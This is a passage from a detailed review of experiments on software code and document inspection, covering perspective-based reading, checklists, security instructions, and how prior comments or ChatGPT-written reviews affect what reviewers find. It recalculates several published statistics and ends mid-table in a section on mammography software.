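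The results for individuals are more interesting for narrowing. Basili and colleagues expected the benefit to appear in teams, because each reader was meant to cover only part of the document. But in 1995, individual readers with a perspective found 32% of the defects in the general documents, compared with 25% before. The difference for individuals was not significant in the other three comparisons. Nobody had defined in advance which defects a perspective targeted, so g and l cannot be separated. Still, a reader who finds more defects in total has gained more than they have lost.

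This individual improvement probably accounts for most of the team improvement too. Three readers working independently would together find 57% of the defects if each found 24.6%, and 69% if each found 32.1%. The simulated teams found fewer, 48% and 62%, as one would expect if some defects are easy for everyone. If the perspective teams had fallen short by the same proportion as the others, they would have found about 58%. By this rough estimate, ten of the 14 extra percentage points came from better individual reading, and the other four or five may have come from the perspectives covering different defects.

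Not all the developers followed their instructions. Those with less experience seemed to stick to the perspective more closely, and one said it helped to focus the questions. More experienced developers were more likely to fall back on old habits ("I reverted to what I normally do"). Experience in the role of tester, designer or user had almost no relation to how many defects a reader found.

Experiments with students produced broadly similar results, according to Regnell and colleagues' survey of earlier work. At Kaiserslautern in Germany, 51 students read the two general documents from the NASA study, and both individuals and simulated teams found more defects with perspectives than with ad hoc reading. In a 1998 trial with 66 students at Maryland, individuals also found more defects with perspectives, but fewer per hour. The benefit was significant for students with little or medium experience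 but not for the most experienced. An experiment with 48 students at Trondheim in Norway compared the original instructions with a longer, more detailed version. Students with the longer version spent more time but did not find more defects.

### The Bosch study

Bosch Telecom wanted to train its programmers in code inspection because about half of the defects found in late testing came from the code. Laitenberger and colleagues built their experiment into the training course. Sixty professional programmers took part in three runs of 20. In each run, half used the checklist first and half used a perspective first, which avoids the main weakness of the NASA design. The programmers came in groups that suited their work schedules, so the researchers could not assign them at random.

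The study used six modules of C code, each with 375 to 915 lines and 8 to 16 known defects. The module's author or another experienced developer had planted typical defects that a compiler would not catch. If a participant found a real defect that was not on the list of known defects, the researchers added it and marked everyone's reports again.

Each team had two readers and no time limit. Both readers answered the same questions when using the checklist, but when using perspectives, one was the code analyst and the other the tester. The analyst and tester both began by drawing a diagram of which functions call which, then worked upwards from the functions that call no others. The analyst worked out what each sequence of assignments did and combined these results to describe the whole function. The tester chose test cases that would exercise every branch and loop.

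Teams found on average between 58% and 78% of the defects, depending on the run and the technique, and teams using perspectives found more in all three runs. Their advantage was about 13, 9 and 15 percentage points, judging by the study's effect sizes and standard deviations. The one-sided p-values were 0.007, 0.10 and 0.02.

Laitenberger and colleagues summarised these results as a mean effect size of 1.08. An effect size expresses a difference as a multiple of the spread in the results, and by a common convention 0.8 is large. But the researchers reduced the spread to account for the same people using both techniques. With the ordinary spread between teams, the three effect sizes are 0.79, 0.42 and 1.06. Their average, 0.76, is fairer to compare with the convention and is still substantial.

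The combined p-value for the detection rate in their 1999 report is wrong. It should be about 0.001, not 0.000016. They used Fisher's method, which adds up the natural logarithms of the separate p-values and multiplies the sum by −2. If none of the runs had a real effect, the result would follow a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom for each test, so three tests give six, as the report's own description of the method implies. The result was 22.14, and the p-value in the report is the one for two degrees of freedom.

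The same slip affects the results on effort. The printed value of 0.001 for reading time per defect should be about 0.035. All the corrected values remain below the researchers' threshold of 0.1, so their conclusions stand, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

Extra effort doesn't seem to explain the advantage. In the first run, participants took 146 minutes with a perspective and 115 with the checklist, and in the second run they took 133 and 119. But in the third run they were quicker with a perspective, at 151 minutes compared with 168, and the advantage in detection was the largest of the three. Still, when asked which technique was easiest to use, 34 of the 60 participants chose the checklist, 11 chose perspectives, and 13 chose the way they normally read code.

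The study had no ad hoc group, because having 60 engineers also read code in their usual way would have cost too much. It therefore can't show whether the perspectives helped or the checklist did harm. Harm from the checklist is a real possibility, since the professionals at Lucent found fewer defects with a checklist than without one. Laitenberger and colleagues also tested detection rates only for teams, so it is unclear whether individual readers found more defects or just different ones.

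A smaller trial had a similar result. In *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection*, Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues (1999) had 18 practitioners inspect software designs drawn in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams. With perspectives, teams found 58% of the defects, on average 41% more defects than with a checklist.

### The Osaka study

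Fifty-nine third-year students at Osaka University also inspected UML diagrams in 2001, but with a different outcome. The experiment, by Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues, is reported in *An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading*. They gave 21 students a checklist of 20 questions and assigned the other 38 the perspective of a user, a designer or an implementer. Each student inspected the design of either a seminar booking system or a hospital system, both with 15 planted defects. On average, students found 70% of the defects with the checklist and 69% with a perspective. When the researchers combined the students into simulated teams of three, the checklist teams did better.

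The two percentages seem to be shares of different totals. Checklist readers received all the diagrams, while each perspective reader received only the ones relevant to that perspective. According to Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, checklist readers took 63 minutes on average and needed 6.2 minutes per defect, so each found about ten defects. Perspective readers took 51 minutes and needed 10.2 minutes per defect, so each found about five. Five is only a third of the 15 defects, so the 69% makes sense only as a share of the defects in the diagrams each perspective reader was given.

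This would largely explain the team result. Only the user saw the activity diagrams, which had four defects, and only the implementer saw the component diagram, which had three. A perspective team therefore had just one reader for each of these seven defects, and could be expected to find about 69% of them. Three checklist readers who each found 70% independently would together find 97%. The students with perspectives may still have read the diagrams they were given well.

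The researchers compared the teams in billions of groupings. The checklist teams did better in 98% of the groupings for the seminar system and in nearly all of those for the hospital system. All the groupings reuse the results of the same 59 students, so the number of groupings adds little to the evidence.

The Osaka study is therefore a poor test of whether a perspective narrows a reader's attention, but it is a useful warning about how to divide up work. If specialists never see most of the material, their losses on defects outside their area are as large as they can be, and by the formula for teams, the team is unlikely to make up for them.

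### Ciolkowski's aggregation

Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, combined the available experiments and found no clear positive effect on team effectiveness. For requirements documents, teams using perspective-based reading found more defects than teams using ad hoc reading, but fewer than teams using checklists. He also found "strong indicators of researcher bias".

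Many of the favourable results come from a small group of researchers. Laitenberger co-authored the NASA study and the Kaiserslautern, Bosch and UML studies that followed. Shull, who also co-authored the NASA study, ran the 1998 trial at Maryland. The Osaka researchers, however, had no part in the NASA study. Ciolkowski had led the Kaiserslautern experiment, so he was hardly a hostile outsider.

Researchers can introduce this kind of bias without being dishonest. As with the Maryland scenarios, they may teach their own technique better, and they may also write a weak checklist to compare it with. At Bosch, the same trainer taught both techniques to everyone, so even a slight preference for one could have influenced all three runs. Reversing the order of the techniques does not prevent this.

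The aggregation ranks perspectives above ad hoc reading but below checklists, which implies that checklists are better than ad hoc reading. In the Maryland experiment and at Lucent they were not. The aggregation's two comparisons may rest on different experiments with different readers, documents and checklists, so the inference doesn't have to hold. Its result for requirements documents also doesn't contradict the one at Bosch, where the programmers were reading code. But *PBR vs. checklist* (2006), a replication of an earlier experiment on requirements documents, is direct evidence against the aggregation's result, because its readers found significantly more defects with perspectives than with a checklist.

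Together, the trials provide moderate evidence that perspective-based reading works better than unguided reading, but it is still unclear whether it works better than a good checklist. The Bosch study is the strongest evidence for the method, and it would be more convincing if researchers with no stake in the method had repeated it on code.

### Do different perspectives find different defects?

The argument for covering a document with specialists depends on testers and designers finding different defects, which most of these trials did not test directly. Regnell and colleagues did test it, at Lund University in Sweden. Thirty students close to finishing their degrees read one of the two general documents from the NASA study, ten each as users, testers and designers. The researchers balanced the three groups by the students' self-reported experience. Every student then modeled the system.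 The users described typical uses, the testers divided possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, and the designers drew up a structured design.

Readers using the three perspectives did not differ significantly in how many defects they found, in total or per hour. They also found much the same defects. A test of the pattern of defects found showed no significant difference between perspectives (p = 0.91 for the parking garage document and 0.65 for the cash machine document). Defects that many readers found from one perspective tended to be found by many readers from another. Only the designers and testers on the cash machine document showed no clear correlation.

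The students found 24 defects in each document, and readers from all three perspectives found ten of these. Only three defects in the parking garage document and five in the other were found by readers from just one perspective. Regnell and colleagues warn against reading too much into such counts, which depend heavily on the number of readers. With five readers per perspective, one student who spots a defect can move it from one category to another.

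The detailed results allow a more direct test of the coverage argument. Regnell and colleagues list how many of the five readers from each perspective found each defect. From these counts, we can calculate how many defects a team of three would have found on average with one reader from each perspective, and how many with all three readers from the same perspective.

| | One reader from each perspective | Three readers from the same perspective |
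|---|---|---|
| Parking garage (30 defects) | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Cash machine (29 defects) | 14.9 | 14.4 |

A team with mixed perspectives would have found no more defects than a team sharing one perspective in one document, and half a defect more in the other. The figures for teams sharing a perspective are averages over the three kinds of team, whose results varied somewhat. Three designers reading the cash machine document would have found 16.6 defects, more than the mixed team, while three users would have found 12.9.

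With so few readers, these averages are imprecise and could hide a modest benefit from mixing. Regnell and colleagues simulated their own test and concluded that 30 readers were enough to detect relatively small differences between perspectives, but the test is less reliable than usual with counts this low. They add that other perspectives, or better instructions for the same ones, might produce larger differences between readers.

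At Kaiserslautern, the researchers sorted the defects into five classes and found that the perspectives didn't differ significantly in detecting any class. But in *PBR vs. checklist*, members of teams using perspectives overlapped less in the defects they found than members of teams using a checklist. That suggests some division of labour, although Laitenberger and colleagues' model shows that a smaller overlap isn't necessarily why a team finds more defects.

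The formula for teams is still correct, but the readers at Lund who were meant to specialise did not. If g and l are both close to zero, combining perspectives has almost no advantage. The gains at NASA and Bosch then need another explanation, most likely that drawing diagrams and writing tests made each person read more carefully. This fits the NASA figures, where most of the improvement came from individuals. It fits less well with Lanubile and Calefato's experiment at Bari, where perspective-based scenarios did no better than focused checklists without those steps.

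The Lund result also weakens the case that a perspective causes narrowing. The hope for better coverage and the fear of narrowing both assume that instructions change which defects a reader finds, but testers at Lund found most of the defects that designers found. The result doesn't rule narrowing out, because every reader at Lund had a perspective, and all three perspectives could have distracted readers from the same defects. The instructions were also broad. The original procedure for testers has the reader check whether every requirement makes sense. An aid that points to a single line of a program, or an instruction that limits one of several AI judges to a single class of defect, leaves far more of the work outside its focus.

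## Checklists in code review: from Hatton's null result to security reviews

Of the NASA, Bosch and Maryland experiments, only Maryland's compared reading with a checklist to reading without one. Its checklist readers found no more defects than its ad hoc readers, but they were reading requirements documents and only a few teams used the list. Programmers mostly use checklists on code. Several researchers have tested whether a checklist helps there, and the largest experiment found almost no difference.

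### Hatton's experiment

Hatton (2008), in *Testing the value of checklists in code inspections*, gave 238 engineers half an hour each to read a 62-line C program that contained about 26 defects. Hatton assigned 106 of them to use a checklist and 132 to work without one. Both groups found just over half of the defects on average. The engineers with the checklist found 13.97, and those without it found 13.40.

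Whether chance could explain a gap of 0.57 depends on how much engineers differ from one another. Their totals had a standard deviation of a little over five defects. With groups of 106 and 132, that gives the gap a standard error of about 0.673, so

z = (13.97 − 13.40) / 0.673 ≈ 0.85

If the checklist made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 40% of the time. The preprint of Hatton's article gives z as 0.055, which would raise that figure to 96%, but this value doesn't match the averages and spreads the article reports. The gap isn't close to statistically significant with either value.

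The corrected figure does matter for estimating how large a benefit the experiment could have missed. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 1.32 defects, on each side of the observed gap, so it runs from about −0.75 to +1.89 defects. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with a checklist that helps the average engineer find two more defects. The upper limit would raise the detection rate by about 7 percentage points, which is 14% more defects than the engineers found unaided. The checklist might also have lowered the detection rate by up to 3 percentage points.

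This makes Hatton's null result much more informative than one from a few teams. If the checklist helped at all, it helped only a little, at least for this program and this list.

The program had unusually many defects, though, with about two for every five lines, whereas the Aetna inspections found 38 in every thousand statements. A checklist may be of little use to an engineer when defects are almost everywhere. The pace was more realistic. Reading 62 lines in half an hour is close to the 100 lines an hour that *Practical Code Inspection for Object-Oriented Systems*, by Dunsmore, Roper and Wood, describes as comparable to published industrial rates.

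Hatton's experiment can't show whether the checklist narrowed the engineers' attention, because every defect that counted was on the list, so t is 1. The experiment was otherwise large enough to detect quite modest narrowing. If half of the 26 defects had been missing from the list, it would have had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 1.3 in the average number of unlisted defects each engineer found.

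The gain from a checklist like this is so small that even a slight narrowing of reviewers' attention could cancel it. Hatton's best estimate of g is 0.57 out of 26, or about 2.2 percentage points. Suppose a checklist covers 64% of the defects in another program, the share that the three most common types made up in IBM's sample analysis. A loss of 3.9 points on the remaining 36% would then cancel a 2.2-point gain on the listed defects.

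Hatton also studied pairs of reviewers and found that, surprisingly, the two members' results appeared independent. If each engineer has a 52.5% chance of finding any given defect, two independent engineers will together find about 77%, or 20 of the 26. Pairs should normally find fewer, because some defects are easy for everybody. If Hatton's engineers missed different defects by chance, a second reader with the same instructions would add a lot, contrary to what Porter and colleagues expected.

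### Engineers' internal checklists

Hatton suggested that a checklist of the defects in the program made so little difference because engineers carry their own internal checklists. People who have written C for years have learned which mistakes to expect, usually through hard experience, and a printed list mostly repeats them. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), based on observations of experienced reviewers, likewise describes reviewers as having their own established strategies.

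If Hatton is right, "ad hoc" is a misleading name for how professionals read, because the engineers in both groups of the experiment already had similar checklists in their heads. One group also had a checklist on paper.

The suggestion is attractive, but it came after the result, so it needs support from other evidence. If it is right, checklists should help novices, whose internal lists are short, and should help experienced reviewers when they cover kinds of defect that those reviewers don't usually consider. Later experiments bear on both predictions, although they weren't designed to test them.

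### Novices and students

One industrial study followed five engineers who were new to reviewing as they reviewed 20 modules. Checklists seemed to help them, but may also have limited what they found outside the list. Critics of checklists feared this pattern, but the evidence for it is slight. With five people, one engineer's habits can shape the whole result, and reviewing 20 modules doesn't solve this, because the same engineer brings the same habits to every module.

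A student experiment in Nigeria went against checklists, more clearly than its own conclusion suggests. Akinola and Osofisan (2009), in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques*, gave 20 final-year students at the University of Ibadan a 156-line Java program for matrix arithmetic, in which they had planted 18 defects. Ten students read with a checklist and ten without. They all used a web page that displayed the code and recorded how long they took. Akinola and Osofisan reported no significant difference in defects found, time or false alarms. But they also printed each student's results, which give these averages:

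| | Ad hoc | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 18 | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| Minutes spent | 59 | 42 |
| Defects found per hour | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| False alarms | 3.0 | 2.9 |

The ad hoc readers found 46% of the defects and the checklist readers 33%. An ordinary t-test on the 20 students gives a p-value of about 0.005, well below the usual threshold. The researchers probably missed this difference because they sorted the ten students in each group into four simulated teams of one to four people, which left only four results per group to compare.

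Students with a checklist found defects just as quickly as the others but stopped 17 minutes earlier. The difference in time is borderline (p is about 0.05), so it may be partly luck. One possible explanation is that students with a checklist feel finished once they have answered the last question, while students without one have no such signal and keep looking. Stopping early is one way a checklist could cause narrowing. The Ibadan results can't confirm that it did, because they give only each student's total and don't separate the defects that the list covered from the others.

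Other experiments with students favoured checklists. Oladele and Adedayo (2016), in *Experimental Study of Checklist-Based Reading and Adhoc Reading for Code Inspection*, found that readers with a checklist took less time and improved quality more than those without one. The checklist readers also raised half as many false alarms, according to *Less is More* by Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022). Dunsmore and colleagues found that a checklist was the most effective of three reading techniques in student inspections, but recommended combining all three. These results concern overall performance and don't settle the question of narrowing.

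So novices do not benefit from checklists as reliably as Hatton's suggestion implies. Most of these experiments are small, and they used different lists, programs and students, any of which could explain why their results differ.

### The jEdit experiment

Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, ran a more careful experiment, whose design peer reviewers had approved before data collection. They hired 70 Java developers from a software outsourcing company in India and analysed the results of 67. The developers were professionals, but 72% of them did not commonly review code.

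Each developer reviewed three changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor. A small change of 31 lines had 3 defects, and two larger ones had 9 and 10. The researchers assigned the developers at random to one of three conditions:

- Ad hoc reviewers worked as they liked.
- Checklist reviewers had a sidebar with 18 questions, grouped by whether they applied to the whole change, to each class or to each method. (A method is a named block of code that performs one task, and a class is a group of methods and the data they work on.)
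- Guided reviewers had the same 18 questions, but the software took them through the code one class and one method at a time. It highlighted the relevant piece of code, displayed only the questions that applied to it, and did not let the reviewer continue without marking each one as checked.

The guided version turned the checklist into a procedure without changing the questions, so any difference between the two should come from the steps.

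The researchers expected both aids to help reviewers find more defects by lowering cognitive load, the amount of working memory a task takes up. A reviewer with a list doesn't need to remember what to look for, and a guided reviewer also doesn't need to keep track of which parts are left. This should leave more of their limited working memory for understanding the code.

In practice they found very few. The published percentages and the size of the sample imply the following counts, which leave out reviews that lasted under five minutes or produced no comments:

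| | Ad hoc | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change, 3 defects | 6 finds by 27 people (7%) | 9 finds by 22 people (14%) | 9 finds by 15 people (20%) |
| Large change A, 9 defects | 20 finds by 26 people (9%) | 12 finds by 18 people (7%) | 8 finds by 15 people (6%) |
| Large change B, 10 defects | 3 finds by 25 people (1%) | 8 finds by 20 people (4%) | 3 finds by 13 people (2%) |

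The developers detected defects 78 times in total, or little more than once each across three reviews. Average detection rates over all three changes were 7.0% for ad hoc reviewers, 9.7% with the checklist and 7.3% with the guided version. These differences were not statistically significant.

Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues found some significant differences within individual changes. The guided checklist raised the detection rate on the small change, and the ordinary checklist helped on large change B. But the result for large change B depends on eight finds in one group and three in another. The researchers also made 16 such comparisons and accepted p-values up to 0.1, so one or two would probably be significant by chance. The guided checklist's advantage on the small change disappeared when they controlled for stress, hours already worked and time spent on the review.

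The guided reviewers also took longer, spending 82 minutes on the three reviews, compared with 51 for ad hoc reviewers and 52 for those with the ordinary checklist. The researchers suspect that being led through every method becomes oppressive in a large change, and that reviewers need freedom to move around. Similarly, Lanubile and Calefato found at Bari that adding steps to a focused checklist brought no benefit.

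Reviewers also rated their cognitive load on a seven-point scale after each change. On large change B, those with the ordinary checklist reported a load 0.6 points lower than the ad hoc reviewers did, as predicted. But on the small change, reviewers who reported a higher load found more defects. The researchers suggest that novices have to invest mental effort to find anything. Or conscientious people may both try harder and find more, in which case the load itself did not help. Either way, the effort the checklist saved had no clear benefit, which counts against the argument that hints free a reviewer to find other defects by taking over part of the work.

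The tasks may have been too hard to show whether any aid helps. On the two larger changes, developers answered fewer than half of the questions about what the code did. Many were also tired, since 39 had already worked more than eight hours. Asking whether a loop ends correctly is of little use to someone who hasn't understood what the loop is for. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the idea that novices need a list, but suggests that a list can't replace an understanding of the program.

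The study doesn't measure narrowing either. The researchers asked developers to report defects even if no question on the checklist covered them, but they had written at least one question for every known defect, so t is 1, as in Hatton's experiment.

### Asking for security defects

Hatton's other prediction is about defects that competent reviewers don't usually think about, and security defects are good candidates. *SeRe* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that only 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, addressed security. Reviewers elsewhere often flagged resource leaks but missed SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the program runs them.

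Such omissions might come from ignorance or from inattention. Braz and colleagues had found signs of inattention in an earlier experiment, where many developers who at first missed a well-known vulnerability found it once the researchers told them that the code contained one. But those developers were also looking at the code for a second time, and that alone might have helped them find it. The 2022 experiment avoided this problem by giving different instructions to different people from the start.

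The researchers recruited 150 participants online. Most were professional developers, and 65% of all participants reviewed code daily. Each reviewed a 160-line Java change that let users register for a web service. The change contained two vulnerabilities. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file if a database operation failed, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method of scrambling data that attackers can now break.

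One group received no special instructions. The other three were told that the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a vulnerability. Two of these groups also had a checklist based on one from OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance for programmers. The researchers cut the original 78 items to 22 for a general version, which included some questions irrelevant to the change, and to seven for a tailored version with only relevant questions. Both versions included questions about the two vulnerabilities.

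| | Developers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The article prints the last percentage as 61%, but 28 out of 41 is 68%.)

The security instruction had a far bigger effect than any checklist in these experiments. Of the 117 developers who received it, 84 (72%) found at least one vulnerability, compared with 8 of the 33 (24%) who did not. Developers with the instruction were therefore three times as likely to find something. Braz and colleagues describe them as eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but eight is the ratio of the odds, which were 84 to 33 (about 2.5) with the instruction and 8 to 25 (0.32) without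 it.

Comments from developers who did not get the instruction support the explanation that they were looking for something else. One reported "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". Others assumed that someone else would assess security. If engineers do read with an internal checklist, many of these developers' lists apparently lacked security, and a one-sentence instruction was enough to add it.

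The printed checklists had no detectable benefit beyond the instruction alone, but this null result is much less precise than Hatton's. For the use of MD5, the gap between the tailored list and the instruction alone is 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −13 to +28. For the password in the log, the gap is zero, give or take 22 points. Both intervals are wide enough to include a useful benefit. Only 165 of the 522 people who opened the experiment completed it, so those who did may also have been unusually diligent.

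Still, the developers' explanations suggest why the checklists did so little. Of the 76 developers who had a checklist, 32 considered it helpful. Some had gone back to the logging code after reading the relevant question. Others had already found the vulnerability, and a few ignored the list or read it only after finishing the review. The most common reason for missing the use of MD5 despite the checklist was not knowing that it was unsafe. One developer had noticed the method and "estimated during the review that it was a good choice". A question about whether an algorithm is strong enough can direct a reviewer to the right line, but the reviewer must already know whether that algorithm is safe.

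In this respect, a hint could do more than even the tailored checklist. The researchers wrote those seven questions for this particular change, so they were closer to hints than ordinary checklist questions are. But the questions didn't indicate that anything was wrong. A hint that the program uses MD5, which attackers can break, would have given that developer the missing information.

Braz and colleagues also considered whether finding one vulnerability made reviewers stop looking for the other. They were concerned about the group without instructions, where nobody found both. They recalculated the results as if everyone who found one vulnerability had found both, and the effect of the instruction remained. The other three groups allow a more direct check. Of those 117 developers, 54 found the password in the log, 73 found the use of MD5, and 43 found both. If the two finds were independent,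 about 34 would have found both. These results show no sign that finding one vulnerability distracted people from the other, although differences in skill could mask a modest distraction, since better reviewers are more likely to find both.

That check concerns two defects of the same general kind, and the instruction targeted both. The researchers had removed every other problem they knew of from the code, so the experiment could not show whether focusing on passwords makes developers overlook defects unrelated to security, such as a faulty loop.

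This gap matters because vulnerabilities are usually a small share of all defects. Averaged over the two vulnerabilities, the instruction alone raised the detection rate from 12% to 54%, so g is about 0.42. If vulnerabilities make up 5% of the defects in an ordinary change, the instruction increases the total number of defects found only if it lowers the detection rate for the other 95% by less than about 2.2 percentage points. A team might accept a bigger loss, since one leaked password file can do more damage than many small errors, but it needs an estimate of the loss to make that decision sensibly.

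Experimenters have since turned to other aids. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), for example, 29 practitioners worked with machine-written reviews instead of checklists. The closest test of narrowing in current code review doesn't involve a checklist either. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli examined whether 85 developers who could see an earlier reviewer's comment overlooked other types of defect.

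## Human reviewers shown someone else's findings

Human reviewers, like AI judges given hints, are sometimes told before they start that a particular place has a defect. A colleague may already have commented on the change, or software may have marked suspicious spots. Several experiments have compared reviewers who could see such findings with reviewers who couldn't. The results for flagged defects are mostly unsurprising, so the results for unflagged defects matter more here.

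A finding could make a reviewer miss other defects in at least three ways:

- The reviewer may trust the tool's silence, taking the lack of a comment as evidence that nothing is wrong. One respondent to a survey in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) feared that reviewers would think "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".
- The reviewer may stop early, feeling finished once there is something to report.
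- The reviewer may anchor on the finding, which means starting from it and not moving far enough away. An anchored reviewer keeps looking near the same lines or for the same type of defect.

If reviewers assume that code the tool hasn't marked is sound, this should do the most harm when the tool has marked nothing, though it should also prevent some false alarms. If they stop early, the review should be shorter and they should be less likely to find any unflagged defect. If they anchor on the flagged defect, they should mainly miss defects that are unlike it or far from it, and they might even find more of the similar ones nearby.

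### One comment from a colleague

Spadini and colleagues gave each of their 85 participants one of two short Java changes. Two thirds were programmers, and the rest were mostly researchers and students. Each change contained three planted defects, two of one type and one of another. About half of the participants saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two matching defects. The researchers then counted how many people found the other two defects, one of which was of the same type as the flagged defect.

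The comment on the first change was about a missing value. A Java method often crashes when it receives null instead of the object it expects, but reviewers rarely check for this because they assume the calling code already has. The comment on the second change was about a wrong result in an unusual case, which reviewers normally look for.

| Unflagged defect | Found with the comment | Found without it |
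|---|---|---|
| First change, same type (missing value) | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First change, other type (wrong result) | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second change, same type (wrong result) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second change, other type (missing value) | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues concluded that existing comments remind reviewers of defects they would otherwise overlook, and don't distract them from other defects. The reminder effect is large and resembles what Braz and colleagues found when a one-sentence instruction made many more developers notice security defects.

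The evidence that comments don't distract is much weaker. People who had seen the comment were 16 percentage points less likely to find the other type of defect in the first change, and 5 points less likely in the second. Combining the two changes gives a loss of about 10 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 29 to a gain of 10. The researchers argued that a larger sample would at most have revealed a trivial effect, but a real loss of 16 points would not be trivial. If the figures for the first change were exact, g would be 0.50 and l would be 0.16. The comment would then reduce the total number of defects found whenever fewer than about a quarter of the remaining defects were of the flagged type.

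Early stopping poorly explains any loss. Reviewers who stopped after reading the comment would have missed both remaining defects more often, but in the first change they found the similar one far more often. The researchers also checked whether finding one defect made people less likely to find a second, and found no significant effect. Reviewers also had little reason to assume the rest of the code was fine, because a single comment from a colleague doesn't imply that.

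The remaining possibility is anchoring. Many of the people who overlooked the missing value in the second change said they had concentrated too much on the algorithm, which was the subject of the comment. But the researchers don't say how many of them had seen the comment, and people can become absorbed in an algorithm without a comment about it.

Spadini and colleagues also tested whether their participants were open to this kind of influence. They flashed words containing the letter T on the screen, then asked whether more English words contain T or some other letter. About 70% of participants leaned towards T, but everyone had seen the words, so some might have leaned towards T without seeing them.

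### A full review from a machine

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues gave reviewers something closer to a complete set of hints. The 29 developers, who had a median of ten years' programming experience, reviewed programs of 75 to 528 lines. Each of the six programs had a Java and a Python version, and the researchers had planted 48 defects across the 12 versions. About 70% of the defects were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code, and the rest made the program behave wrongly.

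Each developer worked under up to three conditions:

- In the first, they reviewed the code without help.
- In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT, using the GPT-4 model. It contained 42% of the planted defects on average, along with many other points.
- In the third, they started from a list of all the planted defects. The researchers had written it themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and presented it as machine-written.

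Reviewers could keep, edit or delete the comments they received, and add their own. The analysis covers 24 reviews per condition, and every condition used the same programs. The table shows averages per review unless labeled otherwise, and the third row is the fourth minus the second.

| | No help | ChatGPT's review | List of planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects in the review provided | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
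| Provided defects that reviewers kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Defects that reviewers added | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| All defects reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of planted defects reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on in all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent | 42 | 56 | 57 |

Tufano and colleagues concluded that a machine-written review strongly influences where reviewers look. Developers given ChatGPT's review reported more defects in total but no more of the planted ones. Two outside developers rated the planted defects most severe (2.2 on a three-point scale) and ChatGPT's additional points least severe (1.6), so the extra output was mostly minor.

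The drop in the number of different lines is weaker evidence than it seems that reviewers searched less widely. Reviewers who start from the same comments and keep most of them will comment on the same lines, even if they search the rest of the program as thoroughly as ever. A single review covered about as many lines with the machine's help as without it. The figures also show only where people commented, and a reviewer may read a line carefully without commenting on it.

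This convergence still matters for teams, because a second reviewer is less useful if both begin with the same machine-written list. Three people who reviewed the Java version of a number-conversion program without help together reported eight defects in places where only one of them had commented. Three people who started from ChatGPT's review reported only three such defects.

The defects that reviewers added are better evidence of whether a list narrows one person's search, and the third condition gives the clearest comparison. Unaided reviewers reported 7.7 defects on average. If these included about half of the four planted defects, roughly 5.7 were not planted. Reviewers given the complete list of planted defects added 5.6 others. This estimate is rough because it treats a median as an average, but it suggests that having the list didn't stop reviewers from finding other defects.

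The second condition is harder to interpret. Reviewers added three fewer defects than they reported unaided, but ChatGPT may have listed three that they would have found anyway. The results for planted defects look more worrying. If reviewers kept about 89% of the planted defects in ChatGPT's review, the average share they kept of everything in it, those would make up 37% of all planted defects. They would then have needed to find only 22% of the planted defects ChatGPT missed to reach 50% in total.

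Whether 22% is low depends on how many of those defects unaided reviewers found, which the article doesn't report. If they found half, l would be about 0.28, a severe loss. ChatGPT may instead have missed the defects that are hard for everyone, but there would be no loss only if unaided reviewers found 89% of the defects ChatGPT listed and 22% of the others. So some narrowing seems likely, though its size is very uncertain. The estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on finding a planted defect was almost zero, but with only 24 reviews per condition, the data are compatible with the review halving or doubling the odds.

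Early stopping again looks unlikely, since reviewers with machine help took longer on average, although the differences were not significant. Those with the list of planted defects spent 17 minutes reading and writing comments and about 40 on everything else, compared with 12 and about 30 for those without help. Each machine-written review pointed to certain lines and left the others without comment, so the design can't separate anchoring from trust in silence. Telling some reviewers that the list was incomplete could have separated the two.

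### Mammograms that the software failed to mark

The clearest evidence about missing hints comes from breast screening. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examines what happens when computer-aided detection (CAD) fails. CAD software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and a trained reader then decides whether to recall the patient for further tests.

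An earlier trial found that the software made no significant difference to how many cancers 50 readers caught. The software missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers in that trial, too few to show how its failures affected readers, so Alberdi and colleagues assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer. The software had marked the right area in ten of the cancers, only wrong areas in eleven, and nothing in the other nine.

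Twenty readers from the earlier trial assessed these cases with the software's output and recalled 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cases were simply difficult, the researchers had 19 other readers assess them without the software, and those readers recalled 68%.

| Type of case | Recalled with the software | Recalled without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
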